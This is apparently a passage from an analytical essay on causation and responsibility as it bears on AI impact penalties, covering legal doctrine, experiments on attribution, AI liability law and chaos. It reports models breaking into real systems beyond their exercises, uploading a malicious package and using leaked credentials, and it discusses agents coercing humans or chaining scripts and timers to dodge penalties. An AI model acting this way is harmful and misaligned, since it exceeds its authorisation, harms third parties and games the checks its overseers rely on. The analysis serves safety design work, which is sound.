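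Hart and Honoré relied on their own sense of how people talk about causes, and critics complained that they had no evidence. Psychologists later tested the bracken story, and participants rated a person who fanned the flames as a more important cause than the wind. Experiments also support the condition that the act be informed. But when Summers wrote, nobody had tested whether pressure on the person makes a difference, and findings were mixed on whether the person must intend the actual outcome.

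### Choices as events

The obvious objection is that a human choice is an event with causes like any other. Let $A = 1$ if an agent insults the camper, $C = 1$ if he lights a fire in response, and $F = 1$ if the forest burns:

$$C = A, \qquad F = C$$

If we set $A$ to 0, there is no fire, so the insult is a cause under the but-for test and every version of the Halpern–Pearl definition. The same equations describe an agent that lights a fuse, with $C = 1$ if the fuse burns, so they don't distinguish the camper from a fuse.

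Even if free choices have no sufficient causes, an agent's earlier action can still cause what results from them. Someone who plants a bomb that explodes only when a certain atom decays causes the explosion, though perhaps nothing determines when the atom decays.

Some critics think the theory gets the philosophical concept of causation wrong. Summers replies that Hart and Honoré's second edition uses ordinary language only to explain what judges mean when they appeal to common sense, so the theory doesn't have to match what philosophers say about causation. This defence is fair, but it concedes that the rule describes where courts stop tracing responsibility. That matters to a designer because causation may well continue past that point.

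Another defence starts from a factual difference between people and physical causes such as fuses. A causal relation is *robust* if it would have held under many other conditions, and people tend to judge intentional actions as more robust than unintentional ones. Someone determined to burn down the forest would have brought matches if there had been no burning bracken, but a breeze could only have spread an existing fire. This explains, without assuming anything about free will, why a determined arsonist seems to replace the earlier actor as the cause of the forest fire. However, it excuses the earlier actor only when the later one would have caused the same effect anyway. It doesn't excuse an agent that suggests arson to a camper who would never have thought of it, even if the camper then acts freely.

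### Turner's three cases

Alex Turner tried to build respect for human choices into an impact penalty. He had earlier designed a penalty called whitelisting, which penalizes every change to objects except changes on an approved list. If such a penalty also counts changes that others make, the agent has a reason to prevent them. Turner called this problem *clinginess*. For example, an agent might keep children out of any room with a vase in it to avoid a penalty.

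He considered a person, Hugh, and an AI that share an environment. Let $E(h, m)$ be the set of immediate and long-term effects that follow if Hugh behaves according to $h$ and the AI according to $m$. The symbol $\varnothing$ again stands for doing nothing.

If each of them makes one choice at the same moment, the AI's effects are

$$E(h, m) - E(h, \varnothing)$$

where the minus sign removes everything in the second set from the first. Hugh has no chance to react, so whatever he breaks is in both sets and drops out.

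If they make repeated choices, Hugh can respond to what the AI does. Suppose the AI plays music, and Hugh finds it so annoying that he sets off the sprinklers. The formula for one choice includes the wet floor among the AI's effects, because Hugh would have left the sprinklers alone if the AI had done nothing. Turner thought this ignored Hugh's right to change his mind. He therefore let Hugh behave in both worlds as if he had seen the AI act. If $h_m$ is what Hugh does after seeing $m$, the penalty covers

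$$E(h_m, m) - E(h_m, \varnothing)$$

and the wet floor drops out, because Hugh now sets off the sprinklers in both worlds.

This works only if earlier actions never change what later actions can do, but they usually do change it. Suppose the AI pushes a vase to the left, where Hugh can reach it, and he smashes it. In the comparison world, the AI never pushed the vase, so Hugh swings at the place where the push would have put it and hits nothing. The vase survives in that world, so the penalty still covers Hugh's decision.

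Turner's solution for the general case is to compare one turn at a time. Let $m_t$ be a plan that copies the AI's first $t$ turns and then does nothing, and let $h_t$ be what Hugh would do after seeing $m_t$. For a plan of $T$ turns, this formula gives the verdicts Turner wanted:

$$E(h_T, m_T) \,\cap\, \bigcup_{t=1}^{T} \big[E(h_{t-1}, m_t) - E(h_{t-1}, m_{t-1})\big]$$

Each bracket contains what turn $t$ adds before Hugh reacts to it. On the turn when the AI pushes the vase, Hugh leaves it alone in both worlds, so the bracket contains only the vase's new position. On the next turn, the vase is within his reach in both worlds and he smashes it in both, so the penalty never covers the breakage.

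The set before the $\cap$ sign contains the effects that actually happen, and the formula excludes all others. Without this condition, the formula would penalize an AI for breaking a vase that it pushed off a table and then caught, because the vase would have broken if the AI had stopped after the push.

The method needs two simulations per turn, so the number of simulations grows with the length of the plan, not with the number of people. But each simulation has to predict what people would do if they had seen something else, and Turner assumed the AI could do this perfectly.

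### The trade-off

The formula treats an AI that points a gun at Hugh and orders him to smash the vase like the AI that pushed it within his reach. In both worlds, the vase is safe until Hugh reacts to the threat, and then he smashes it. An agent could therefore do any amount of damage without a penalty by getting people to do it.

Turner concluded that he had found a trade-off that might be fundamental, not just a flaw in his formulas. The agent has a reason to restrain people if the penalty covers their reactions, and a reason to act through them if it doesn't.

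Victoria Krakovna agreed that exempting human reactions from the penalty could be very bad, but doubted that including them would necessarily reward putting people in stasis, since stasis is itself a large effect. Including them might instead lead the agent to avoid undue influence on people, which seems good. She suggested that there is a different trade-off, between the baselines. The stepwise inaction baseline avoids offsetting but encourages manipulation, and the plain inaction baseline does the reverse. She wondered whether some combination of the two would avoid both problems.

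Turner replied that if stopping people from having effects counted as an effect, he didn't know how to avoid creating a strong incentive to offset. He also questioned what the plain inaction baseline contains. If the AI did nothing, people would probably decide that the design didn't work and try another one, so the baseline would include whatever the next AI did. Designers tend to imagine instead that everyone would carry on as before.

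His reply to the plain baseline is good because people also react to inaction. But Krakovna is right about stasis if the penalty counts each person's lost actions as differences from the baseline. Locking up a town to prevent one broken vase changes far more than breaking the vase would. Clinginess is a greater danger when the interference is small, such as when an assistant discourages its user from sending a risky but reasonable email.

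Krakovna also suggested that the exemption cover not just people but anything in the environment that reacts to the agent. This fits the objection that choices are ordinary events, but it would also exempt damage that an agent does through a mousetrap or a second AI agent, since both react to it.

### Coercion without value judgments

Turner asked how a rule could distinguish between two cases. In one, an AI makes Hugh break a vase at gunpoint. In the other, the AI does something and Hugh then decides to break a vase for his own reasons. Turner wanted a method that didn't depend on values, but grew more pessimistic about finding one. He suspected that any solution would either give the two parties different information in the comparison or use something like the Shapley value.

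The Shapley value alone doesn't distinguish an AI that threatened Hugh from one that only played music he disliked. If the vase breaks only when both the AI and Hugh act, the Shapley value assigns each of them half of the harm either way.

A designer can partly distinguish threats, offers and deception by factual tests, without deciding which outcomes are good. If Hugh refuses a threat, he is worse off, by his own preferences, than if the AI had left him alone, whereas he can turn down an offer and carry on as before. The test for deception is whether Hugh would have made the same choice if he had known what the AI knew.

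The test for threats also picks out legitimate pressure. A shop's agent that tells a customer to pay an overdue bill or face a lawsuit makes refusing worse for the customer, but most people wouldn't call this coercion, because the shop has a right to its money. Excluding such cases requires specifying what people have a right to, which is a value judgment.

Copying common-sense judgments about causation wouldn't avoid values either. Summers describes an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser about a university department where assistants may take pens from the receptionist's desk and professors may not, although both usually do. One morning a professor and an assistant each take a pen, and their acts differ only in that the professor's breaks the rule. Later the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has no pens left. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated the statement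 that the professor caused the problem 2.2 on average, and the same statement about the assistant −1.2.

### How people judge chains with an AI in them

Hart and Honoré wrote about human intervening acts, but an AI's act can also follow a human's. The question is then whether the AI's choice replaces the human's act as the cause of the outcome. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, presented a series of such cases to people in the UK and the US.

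Each participant read a short story in which hacked bank accounts led to financial losses. They rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the losses, how much it was to blame and how well it could foresee the outcome. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without that party's contribution. In the first study, with 50 participants, a user asked an AI to make money and the AI chose to do it by hacking. The AI's average causal rating was 80 and the user's was 42.

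Later studies varied who made which decision, with roughly 50 to 85 people reading each version. These are the average causal ratings:

| Story | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hacking, AI does it | 82 | 62 |
| Human asks for money, AI decides to hack | 51 | 80 |
| AI sets the goal itself and decides to hack | 48 | 78 |
| AI orders the hacking, human does it | 84 | 56 |
| AI asks for money, human decides to hack | 93 | 27 |

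When the hacker chose freely to hack, participants rated the earlier party about 30 points lower, whether the hacker was an AI or a human. But they rated the earlier party higher if it was human. A human who asked only for money scored 51 when an AI decided to hack, while an AI that asked only for money scored 27 when a human decided to hack. If one party explicitly ordered the hacking, participants rated the human as the greater cause, whether the human gave the order or carried it out.

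When a human ordered an AI to hack, participants rated the human 20 points higher as a cause, even though they thought the losses depended about equally on both. Carro and Lagnado attribute this gap to people thinking that an AI has less autonomy. A human who receives a criminal order can refuse it, so obeying looks like a decision, whereas an AI that obeys looks more like a tool.

They then added a developer to the story, who had either skipped security tests or run them and ignored the results. Participants gave the developer a high causal rating in both versions. When the user had asked only for money, adding the developer significantly lowered the user's rating but hardly affected the AI's.

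In the last study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The rating for the user who had asked only for money fell from 51 to 25, though the user had done the same thing. A lawyer could exploit this by describing an AI system in more or less detail. All the studies used variations on one story in which nobody deceived or threatened anyone, so they don't test the exceptions to Hart and Honoré's rule.

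### Misuse and autonomous acts in law

The UK legal statement on AI harms reaches opposite conclusions for human and AI decisions. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains that the statement compares a developer whose AI is misused to a knife manufacturer. The manufacturer presumably knows that some customers will stab people, but it generally isn't liable, because the criminal's independent decision is likely to break the chain of causation. A developer is similarly unlikely to be liable for misuse unless its AI was obviously dangerous, or it could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general the AI's purpose, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for the developer to be liable, according to a passage that Pinsent Masons quotes.

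The comparison is weaker for a system that its developer can monitor and update. A knife manufacturer has no control over a knife after selling it, but a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can often detect misuse and refuse to help. The exception for preventable misuse could therefore cover a large share of cases.

By contrast, an AI's autonomous act usually doesn't break the causal chain, although the drafters accept that it resembles a human decision in substance. If it broke the chain, there might be nobody left to hold responsible. That is a good reason for courts to treat the two differently, but it doesn't apply to training penalties, because a developer can penalise an agent that nobody can sue. If one agent asks another for money and the second decides to hack a bank, the developer can penalise both.

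California has made a similar choice by statute. Under section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI may not argue "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The rule, known as AB 316, took effect in January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee, in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), knew of no defendant that had succeeded by arguing that the AI itself was responsible, but it described one that had tried. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay the passenger $812.02.

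California's statute explicitly allows evidence about causation and foreseeability, so a developer there can still argue that a user's decision was a superseding cause, but not that the AI's decision was. Business groups had worried that the bill would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI behaved.

### When the user is the one who dies

That argument matters most in lawsuits over suicides. Courts have often, but not always, treated a deliberate suicide as a superseding cause. In *Reeves v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2000), a man of sound mind killed himself in a police cell, and the police knew he was at risk. The House of Lords held that his act didn't break the chain of causation, because it was the very act the police had a duty to prevent. It halved the damages because he was partly responsible.

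Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT had coached him towards suicide and isolated him from the people close to him, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If the allegations are true, they bear on whether his choice was free.

OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death. It said that Adam had described suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Its court filing also listed "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" among the possible causes, as Gizmodo reported in *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations*. The point about earlier suicidal thoughts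 is a but-for argument, since it suggests he might have died anyway, while the misuse argument makes his own conduct an intervening act.

Several courts have let such cases go ahead, but none of the three decisions described here settles whether a user's suicide supersedes the company's responsibility. The judge in an earlier suit against Character.AI, another chatbot company, allowed most of the family's claims to proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, as the National Law Review reports in *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). A federal judge then ruled that a similar case pending in state court was not reason enough to pause or dismiss a suit over a murder-suicide, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI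 can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law announced three more suits, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

The same issue arises when a user kills someone else. OpenAI has asked a Florida court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company argues that it couldn't have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

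If a court follows the reasoning in *Reeves*, the causal question will depend largely on whether a chatbot's maker has a duty to protect users from themselves. A maker with that duty can't escape liability by pointing to the act it should have guarded against.

### When the human error comes first

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real systems. An outside partner had built hacking exercises whose instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that most Python programmers use. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database.

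The misconfiguration and the models' decisions both pass the but-for test. Anthropic believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the exercises had been isolated as planned, and in July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September it changed its view and now holds that the models' conduct was misaligned, because they interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and pursued their tasks recklessly. It didn't withdraw its point about isolation, and the two claims are compatible because an event can have several causes.

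Hart and Honoré would ask whether the models' acts were informed, since the models had been given false instructions. We could only guess what a human intruder would have done if he had known the truth, but Anthropic could rerun its models from points in the original logs and change the evidence they saw.

Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it was allowed to attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Because the missing information made such a difference, the people who wrote the exercise, which never specified which systems the model could attack, bear more of the responsibility. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. Its mistaken belief is a much weaker excuse, because with clearer evidence that it wasn't in one, it acknowledged more possible harm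 but still took offensive actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

A third model stopped its attack as soon as it realised that the systems were real, but in most reruns it continued the attack. Someone who read only the original log would have judged the model too favourably, concluding that it attacked only because it had false information.

Anthropic also built a simulated exercise with a similar misconfiguration. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, in about 30%. The newer models acted only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they might behave better on the real internet. Still, because the human error was the same for all three models, the difference in harm came from the models.

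## Weakening attribution with distance, chain length and time

A long chain of events can separate an agent from a harm even if nobody makes a decision along the way. Attributing less of the harm to the agent as the chain gets longer is called attenuation, but a chain can be long in several senses. In each case below, an agent acts on a server, and a customer loses a folder that would otherwise have been safe. Influence is how much the action raised the probability of the loss.

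| What the agent does | Links | Time | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts a script that starts another, and so on, until the thousandth deletes the folder | 1,000 | 1 second | 1 |
| Sets a timer that deletes the folder in ten years | 2 | 10 years | Close to 1 |
| Runs a faulty command that deletes the folder once in a thousand tries | 1 | 1 second | 0.001 |

People call all three kinds of effect "remote", probably because the three quantities usually go together. Most long chains take time, and each link is another chance for something to go wrong. But an agent that builds its own chains can vary the quantities independently, so a designer has to decide which one should reduce the penalty.

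### Two limits that courts tried

In July 1854, a New York Central Railroad engine set fire to the company's woodshed in Syracuse. The fire spread to a house 130 feet away and destroyed it. In *Ryan v. New York Central R.R. Co.* (1866), Judge Hunt held that the company owed the house's owner nothing.

Hunt imagined a fire spreading from house A to house B and eventually to house Z. He thought Z's owner surely couldn't recover damages from whoever started the fire, so liability had to end somewhere, and he ended it at the first building. Under what became known as the first-house rule, a railway is liable only for buildings that its own sparks ignite. In this case the first building was the company's own shed, so Ryan, whose house was next, recovered no damages.

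Hunt's causal argument was that a building that catches fire will predictably burn, while the spread of the fire depends on accidents such as the wind and the materials of the neighbouring houses. This argument is about influence, which the number of buildings measures poorly. Hunt admitted that fires often spread, and a house downwind of a burning woodshed may be in more danger than a house on which a single spark lands. The count is also ambiguous, since a terrace of twenty homes under one roof could be one building or twenty.

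His other argument was that liability for a whole fire could exceed any private fortune, and that people can insure their own houses but not their neighbours'. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts also defended the rule as a way to protect the young railway industry. These are reasons for deciding who should bear the loss, but they don't show that the railway contributed less to the second fire. Abrams (2023) notes in *Relative Proximity and Proximate Causation* that courts everywhere outside New York rejected the rule.

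The common law also held that nobody was guilty of homicide if the victim survived more than a year and a day after the injury. The Tennessee Supreme Court's *State of Tennessee v. Wilbert K. Rogers* traces this rule to the thirteenth century and lists three justifications for it, none of which implies that a cause weakens with time. Doctors couldn't tell whether an old wound had caused a death. Jurors had to rely on their own knowledge and couldn't hear experts. And because every homicide carried the death penalty, judges may have wanted to soften the law.

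Rogers stabbed James Bowdery in the heart in May 1994. During treatment Bowdery went into cardiac arrest, which deprived his brain of oxygen and left him in a coma. He died of a kidney infection fifteen months after the stabbing, and a medical examiner traced the death to the wound. Tennessee's Supreme Court abolished the year-and-a-day rule and upheld the murder conviction, because doctors can now keep badly wounded people alive for much longer and can usually establish why they died. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the rule was obsolete and allowed Tennessee to apply the change to Rogers. Michigan's highest court had pointed out that the old rule could force a choice between ending a victim's life support and letting the attacker escape a murder charge.

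The courts that abolished the rule didn't replace it with a longer time limit. Prosecutors still have to prove causation beyond a reasonable doubt, and the courts thought that was protection enough. A designer could follow their example. Time often makes it harder to establish what caused a harm, which is a reason to require good evidence before penalising an agent, but not to reduce the penalty when the evidence is good.

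### Whether causation comes in degrees

Michael Moore's view that causation comes in degrees and fades along a chain would justify weakening attribution more directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Caesar crossing the Rubicon. If he hadn't, perhaps nobody would be reading the encyclopedia's article today, but so many other events have contributed since then that his responsibility has dwindled to nothing.

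Critics of this view point to a poisoner who sent candy from California to a victim across the country, and to a bomb that lies buried for years before it injures someone. Neither the distance nor the delay seems to make the culprit any less of a cause. A defender can reply that distance and time only roughly indicate how many events lie between cause and effect, and that few did in these cases.

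But counting events has problems too, as Moore acknowledges in a note to *Causation and Responsibility* (1999). Lengthening a row of dominoes doesn't seem to make the first push a weaker cause of the last fall. Moore suggests that causation fades less when the links are of the same type. He also mentions a variation by Alfred Mele, in which the poisoned candy travels by a relay of Pony Express riders instead of by train. It is hard to believe that the extra riders would make the poisoner less responsible. If a penalty ignored repeated links of one type, an agent couldn't reduce it by chaining identical scripts. But the designer would have to define "the same type", and the agent could vary the scripts.

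A more basic objection is that the but-for test doesn't allow for degrees, since the folder either would have survived without the agent's action or wouldn't have. Gardner describes two replies. David Lewis's is that a cause contributes more if smaller changes to it would have made bigger differences to the effect. This gives a bad result for the email that led to a forest fire by being one second late. The email counts as a very large contribution because sending it a moment earlier would have prevented the fire. Alex Kaiserman's reply compares causes by the probabilities that connect them to the effect, which is close to measuring influence and doesn't require counting links.

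Even courts that accept degrees of causation seldom divide liability by them. Gardner explains that the common law mostly uses them to set a threshold: a contribution has to be "substantial", and normally everyone whose contribution passes the threshold is liable for the whole loss. Moore notes that when California's Supreme Court began dividing damages between careless parties, it first based the division on causal responsibility, but changed this to fault before its opinion was published in final form. In *Causal Comparisons*, Strassfeld considers whether the law could apportion responsibility by causation, and finds several meanings in the claim that one thing was a "more important cause" than another. Anyone who quantifies causal strength has to choose among them.

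Benjamin Cardozo, who wrote the majority opinion in *Palsgraf*, thought it useless to argue that distance shouldn't count "if life and experience tell us that it does". This is partly a claim about how people judge, so experiments could support or undermine it. Carro and Lagnado's stories about hacked bank accounts varied who made the decision, so they don't isolate the effect of distance. To do that, an experimenter has to lengthen the chain while keeping the harm equally likely and foreseeable. Otherwise, participants might be lenient only because they assume that long chains usually fail to produce harm.

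*Proximate Cause Explained* (Knobe and Shapiro, 2021) uses research on ordinary causal judgments to explain what courts do. The Stanford Encyclopedia questions whether responsibility should depend on popular views about causation instead of on causation itself. For penalties, there is a further reason for doubt, because training could produce an agent that sets up ten relays just to seem less guilty, which a human wrongdoer rarely does.

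### Three weights on one chain

To formalise attenuation, a designer can multiply the penalty for a harm $H$ by a weight. Here are three candidates:

$$w_{\text{links}} = \gamma^n, \qquad w_{\text{time}} = \delta^t, \qquad w_{\text{prob}} = P(H \mid a) - P(H \mid \varnothing)$$

Here $n$ is the number of links, $t$ is the elapsed time, and $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are numbers between 0 and 1. The last weight is the influence of the action $a$ compared with doing nothing.

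Suppose an agent starts a chain of ten scripts, each of which takes an hour. Each of the first nine has a 99% chance of starting the next, and the tenth has a 99% chance of deleting the folder. The folder is not otherwise at risk. Let $\gamma = 0.9$ per link and $\delta = 0.95$ per hour. The table shows how much of the harm is attributed to the agent under each weight, for this chain and three variations.

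| | Links | Time | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten links in ten hours | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| The same chain, described as twenty links | 12% | 60% | 90% |
| The same ten links, slowed to 100 hours | 35% | 0.6% | 90% |
| One link in one hour, which works half the time | 90% | 95% | 50% |

The second row describes the same events as the first, but an investigator has counted "the script opens" and "the script runs" separately, which reduces the agent's share by almost two thirds. Link counts depend on the causal model, just as the Halpern–Pearl verdicts discussed earlier do, and no choice of $\gamma$ can solve this problem unless the designer also specifies which model to use.

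The probability weight doesn't have this problem because probabilities multiply along the chain. If we split each link into two equally reliable halves, each half works with probability $\sqrt{0.99}$, or about 99.5%. Twenty such halves give $0.995^{20}$, or about 90% again. The time weight also doesn't change when we redescribe the chain, but it treats a slow, reliable chain as harmless.

The probability weight also makes better sense of two American cases than elapsed time does, since time alone would suggest the opposite results. Rogers's victim died fifteen months after being stabbed in the heart, following several medical complications, and the court still held Rogers responsible. Abrams discusses the other case, in which a defective pump caught fire at a Texaco plant. More than two hours later, after the fire was out, an employee named Sue Allbritton slipped while taking a shortcut over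 a pipe rack that was still wet from the firefighting. The Texas Supreme Court held that the pump was too remote a cause. The stabbing made death much more likely, while the pump fire made a fall only slightly more likely. The comparison is imperfect, because one case was criminal and the other civil, and the Texas court also relied on the carelessness of the shortcut.

A designer who uses the probability weight has to avoid applying it twice. Suppose the faulty command deletes a folder once in a thousand tries, and losing a folder is a harm of 100 units. A penalty of 100 units for each actual loss already averages 0.1 units per command, which equals the expected harm. If the designer also multiplies each penalty by 0.001, the average falls to 0.0001 units. An agent could then run the command on a thousand different folders, causing an expected harm of 100 units for an expected penalty of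 0.1. The designer can penalize the agent for the expected harm when it acts or for the full harm when it happens, but shouldn't reduce the penalty for actual harm by its probability.

### Slow poisons and delayed programs

Suppose an agent gains 20 units by deleting a customer's folder, which does 100 units of harm. It won't delete the folder directly if it faces the full penalty. But if the penalty is multiplied by $0.9^n$ for a causal chain of $n$ links, deletion becomes worthwhile at sixteen links, because $100 \times 0.9^{16}$ is about 18.5. If the penalty is instead multiplied by 0.95 for each hour of delay, deletion becomes worthwhile after a delay of 32 hours. The customer loses the same folder in every case. A legal-style threshold wouldn't help, since the agent would add links or wait until it fell below the threshold.

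Slow poisons show the same problem with a more serious harm. An agent that manages a farm has to choose between two pesticides, either of which will get into a neighbour's well and certainly kill him, one in an hour and the other in thirty days. With the same time weight, the agent's share of the death is 95% for the fast pesticide and practically zero for the slow one. The slow pesticide does less harm because the neighbour lives a month longer, but the designer can include that difference in the harm's weight without treating the death as any less the agent's effect.

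Some impact penalties already discount later effects. The inaction rollouts described earlier multiply a difference $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$. If $\gamma = 0.99$, a program that deletes a folder after 100 steps incurs 37% of the full penalty, and one that waits 1,000 steps incurs less than 0.005%. The discount matters most with the stepwise inaction baseline because, as Lindner and colleagues point out, that baseline registers delayed effects only through rollouts.

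There are practical reasons to discount later effects: it keeps the sum over all future steps finite, and predictions about the distant future are often poor. But a timer is easy to predict, so uncertainty is no reason to discount its effect. A designer who stops measuring when a training run ends creates a cruder version of the same loophole, because the effect of any timer that goes off later gets a weight of zero.

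One could use the larger of the link and time weights. The timer has only two links, so it would keep 81% of its penalty, and a long chain of instant scripts would keep nearly all of its penalty. But the agent can make a chain both long and slow. Sixteen scripts that wait two hours each bring both weights below 20%.

With a probability weight, extra links and delays reduce the penalty only if they make the harm less likely. An agent that builds an unreliable chain imposes a smaller risk, so a smaller penalty is reasonable. Like the foreseeability formula, which is built on the same difference, the probability weight distinguishes between the two late emails, whereas link and time weights would excuse both. But it falls to zero when a backup would have done the same damage.

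### Nearer causes that absorb responsibility

Abrams denies that remoteness in itself weakens responsibility, and treats proximity as a relation between two causes of the same effect. If all of $C$'s influence on $E$ runs through $D$, then $D$ is a proximate cause of $E$ *relative to* $C$. Similarly, New York is closer to Boston than Philadelphia is if the only road from Philadelphia to Boston goes through New York. If $C$ also affects $E$ by a separate route, neither cause is more proximate than the other along that route.

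This order doesn't settle who is responsible. To decide that, Abrams starts from the injury and traces back along each causal path, nearest cause first. If the nearest person caused the harm intentionally, that person bears the responsibility and the tracing stops. If that person did nothing wrong, the tracing normally continues to the previous person on the path. A person who was careless but didn't intend the harm may bear only part of the responsibility.

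In the English case *Scott v. Shepherd* (1773), Shepherd threw a lighted firework into a crowded market. It landed on a stall, and a man named Willis threw it away to protect himself. It then landed on the stall of a man named Ryal, who also threw it away, and it exploded in Scott's face. Shepherd is responsible for the injury, rather than Willis or Ryal, and he would still be responsible if two more frightened stallholders had thrown the firework along the way.

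This also deals with the relays and timers. A script can't be at fault, so it takes on none of the responsibility, and the agent that started the first script is responsible for the whole loss however many scripts there were. Splitting each link into two doesn't change the order of the causes, so the verdict depends less on how the chain is described than it would if it were based on counting links. The designer also doesn't have to choose a value for $\gamma$.

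The account also gives the right verdict on both late emails. The innocent agent isn't responsible for the fire because it did nothing wrong, and the other agent is responsible because it intended the fire. But these verdicts depend on judgments of fault and intention, so a designer who wants a value-neutral penalty can't use the account.

It also reopens the loophole for later decisions. If the agent asks a second agent to delete the folder, and the second agent does so knowing that this is forbidden, only the second agent is held responsible. Abrams has a good reason for stopping there in a lawsuit, because once the nearest wrongdoer has fully compensated the victim, there is nothing left for anyone else to pay. That reason doesn't apply to training, where penalising the second agent doesn't discourage the first from asking again. A designer could therefore keep Abrams's order of causes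 but continue tracing past the second agent, and penalise both.

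## Chaotic systems and the very long run

A time weight treats later effects as smaller, but in a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially until the outcomes differ completely. The atmosphere is the standard example. Because it is chaotic, sending an email one second late could lead to a forest fire months later.

If a difference $\delta_0$ doubles every $T$ days, its size after $t$ days is

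$$\delta(t) = \delta_0 \times 2^{t/T}$$

Suppose differences double every two days, and the heat from sending the email changes the speed of a nearby breeze by a ten-billionth of a metre per second. The difference is about a thousand times larger after 20 days, a million times larger after 40 days, and ten billion times larger after 66 days. By then, the wind somewhere is a metre per second faster or slower than it would have been.

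A doubling time of two days is realistic for errors in forecasting large weather patterns. Buizza (2010), in *Horizontal resolution impact on short- and long-range forecast error*, lists estimates of how quickly forecast errors double. The first, in 1966, was five days. More detailed models gave three days in 1969 and 1.85 days in 1982, and by the winter of 2000–01 errors on the second day of a forecast were doubling in 1.42 days. At that rate, a disturbance grows ten-billion-fold in 47 days.

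Smaller features change much faster. Granero Belinchon, Bourgoin and Dubrulle (2026) explain in *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* that errors in predicting a thunderstorm double within minutes. They searched a wind-tunnel recording for stretches where the air speed followed nearly the same course, then tracked how quickly the speeds diverged afterwards. The differences grew exponentially at first, then as a power of time, and stopped growing once the speeds were unrelated.

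The middle stage matters to an agent that wants to have little impact. In standard turbulence theory, two particles of air at a distance $r$ then separate at a speed proportional to the cube root of $r$. If $c$ is the constant of proportionality and $r_0$ the starting distance,

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = c\,r^{1/3} \quad \text{gives} \quad r(t) = \left(r_0^{2/3} + \tfrac{2}{3}ct\right)^{3/2}$$

The distance at a later time doesn't shrink towards zero as $r_0$ does. Halving the disturbance delays its effects by one doubling time in the exponential stage, but hardly at all here. An agent therefore can't keep its effects on the weather small by making only a small disturbance.

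### Who is born

Small delays also change who exists. In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves imagines helping an old lady across the road. This slightly delays other travellers, some of whom will conceive a child that day. If they do so even a few seconds later, a different sperm will probably fertilise the egg, and a different child will be born. Everything that child does depends on the decision to help.

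MacAskill and Mogensen estimate in *The Paralysis Argument* (2019) that an action has probably changed who is conceived once it has altered 700,000 days of people's lives. The estimate is cautious, because 700,000 days include about 25 conceptions if a life lasts 28,000 days and people have one child each. An AI agent that sends a reminder to 700,000 people could reach that total in a day.

MacAskill and Mogensen call chaos theory a red herring here, because systems can be sensitive to small changes without being chaotic. For example, a delay in conception doesn't have to grow before it changes which child is born. They add that chaotic systems can be orderly on a large scale. An email can change the date of a storm, but it won't noticeably change the number of storms in an average decade.

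### Two late emails and a hurricane

Suppose an agent sends an email one second late, and ten weeks later a hurricane hits a city it would have missed if the email had gone out on time. A good rule should attribute the hurricane to the agent only if the agent predicted this effect and delayed the email to cause it, not if the delay was an accident.

| Rule | Accidental delay | Planned delay |
|---|---|---|
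| But-for test | All | All |
| Halpern–Pearl definition | All | All |
| Causal production | All | All |
| Degree of responsibility | All | All |
| Shapley value | Almost none | Almost none |
| Direct result | Probably all | All |
| Foreseeable result | None | All |
| Time weight | Almost none | Almost none |
| Probability weight | None | Almost all |

The but-for test makes the agent a cause of almost every later storm on Earth, since few would have had the same date and path without the delay in sending the email. It also makes everyone else who did anything that day a cause of those storms. The Halpern–Pearl definition has the same problem because, as Halpern proved, it counts every event that passes the but-for test as a cause. Ranking situations by normality doesn't help, because the comparison is with a world in which the email leaves on time, which is normal.

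The hurricane still counts as the agent's effect under causal production. Production requires a connected process, and the disturbance spreads continuously through the air from the computer to the hurricane. Without the disturbance, the rest of the atmosphere would not have been enough to produce this hurricane. Production does exclude the storms that the agent prevented, because nothing can produce an absence. That exclusion is a mistake if the agent deliberately diverts rain from a region with a drought.

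The agent's degree of responsibility is 1, because nothing else has to change for its delay to be decisive. Billions of people also have a degree of 1 for the same hurricane. The Shapley value divides responsibility for the hurricane among them all. If eight billion people each did one thing that day, and there would have been no hurricane had none of them acted, the average share is about one eight-billionth.

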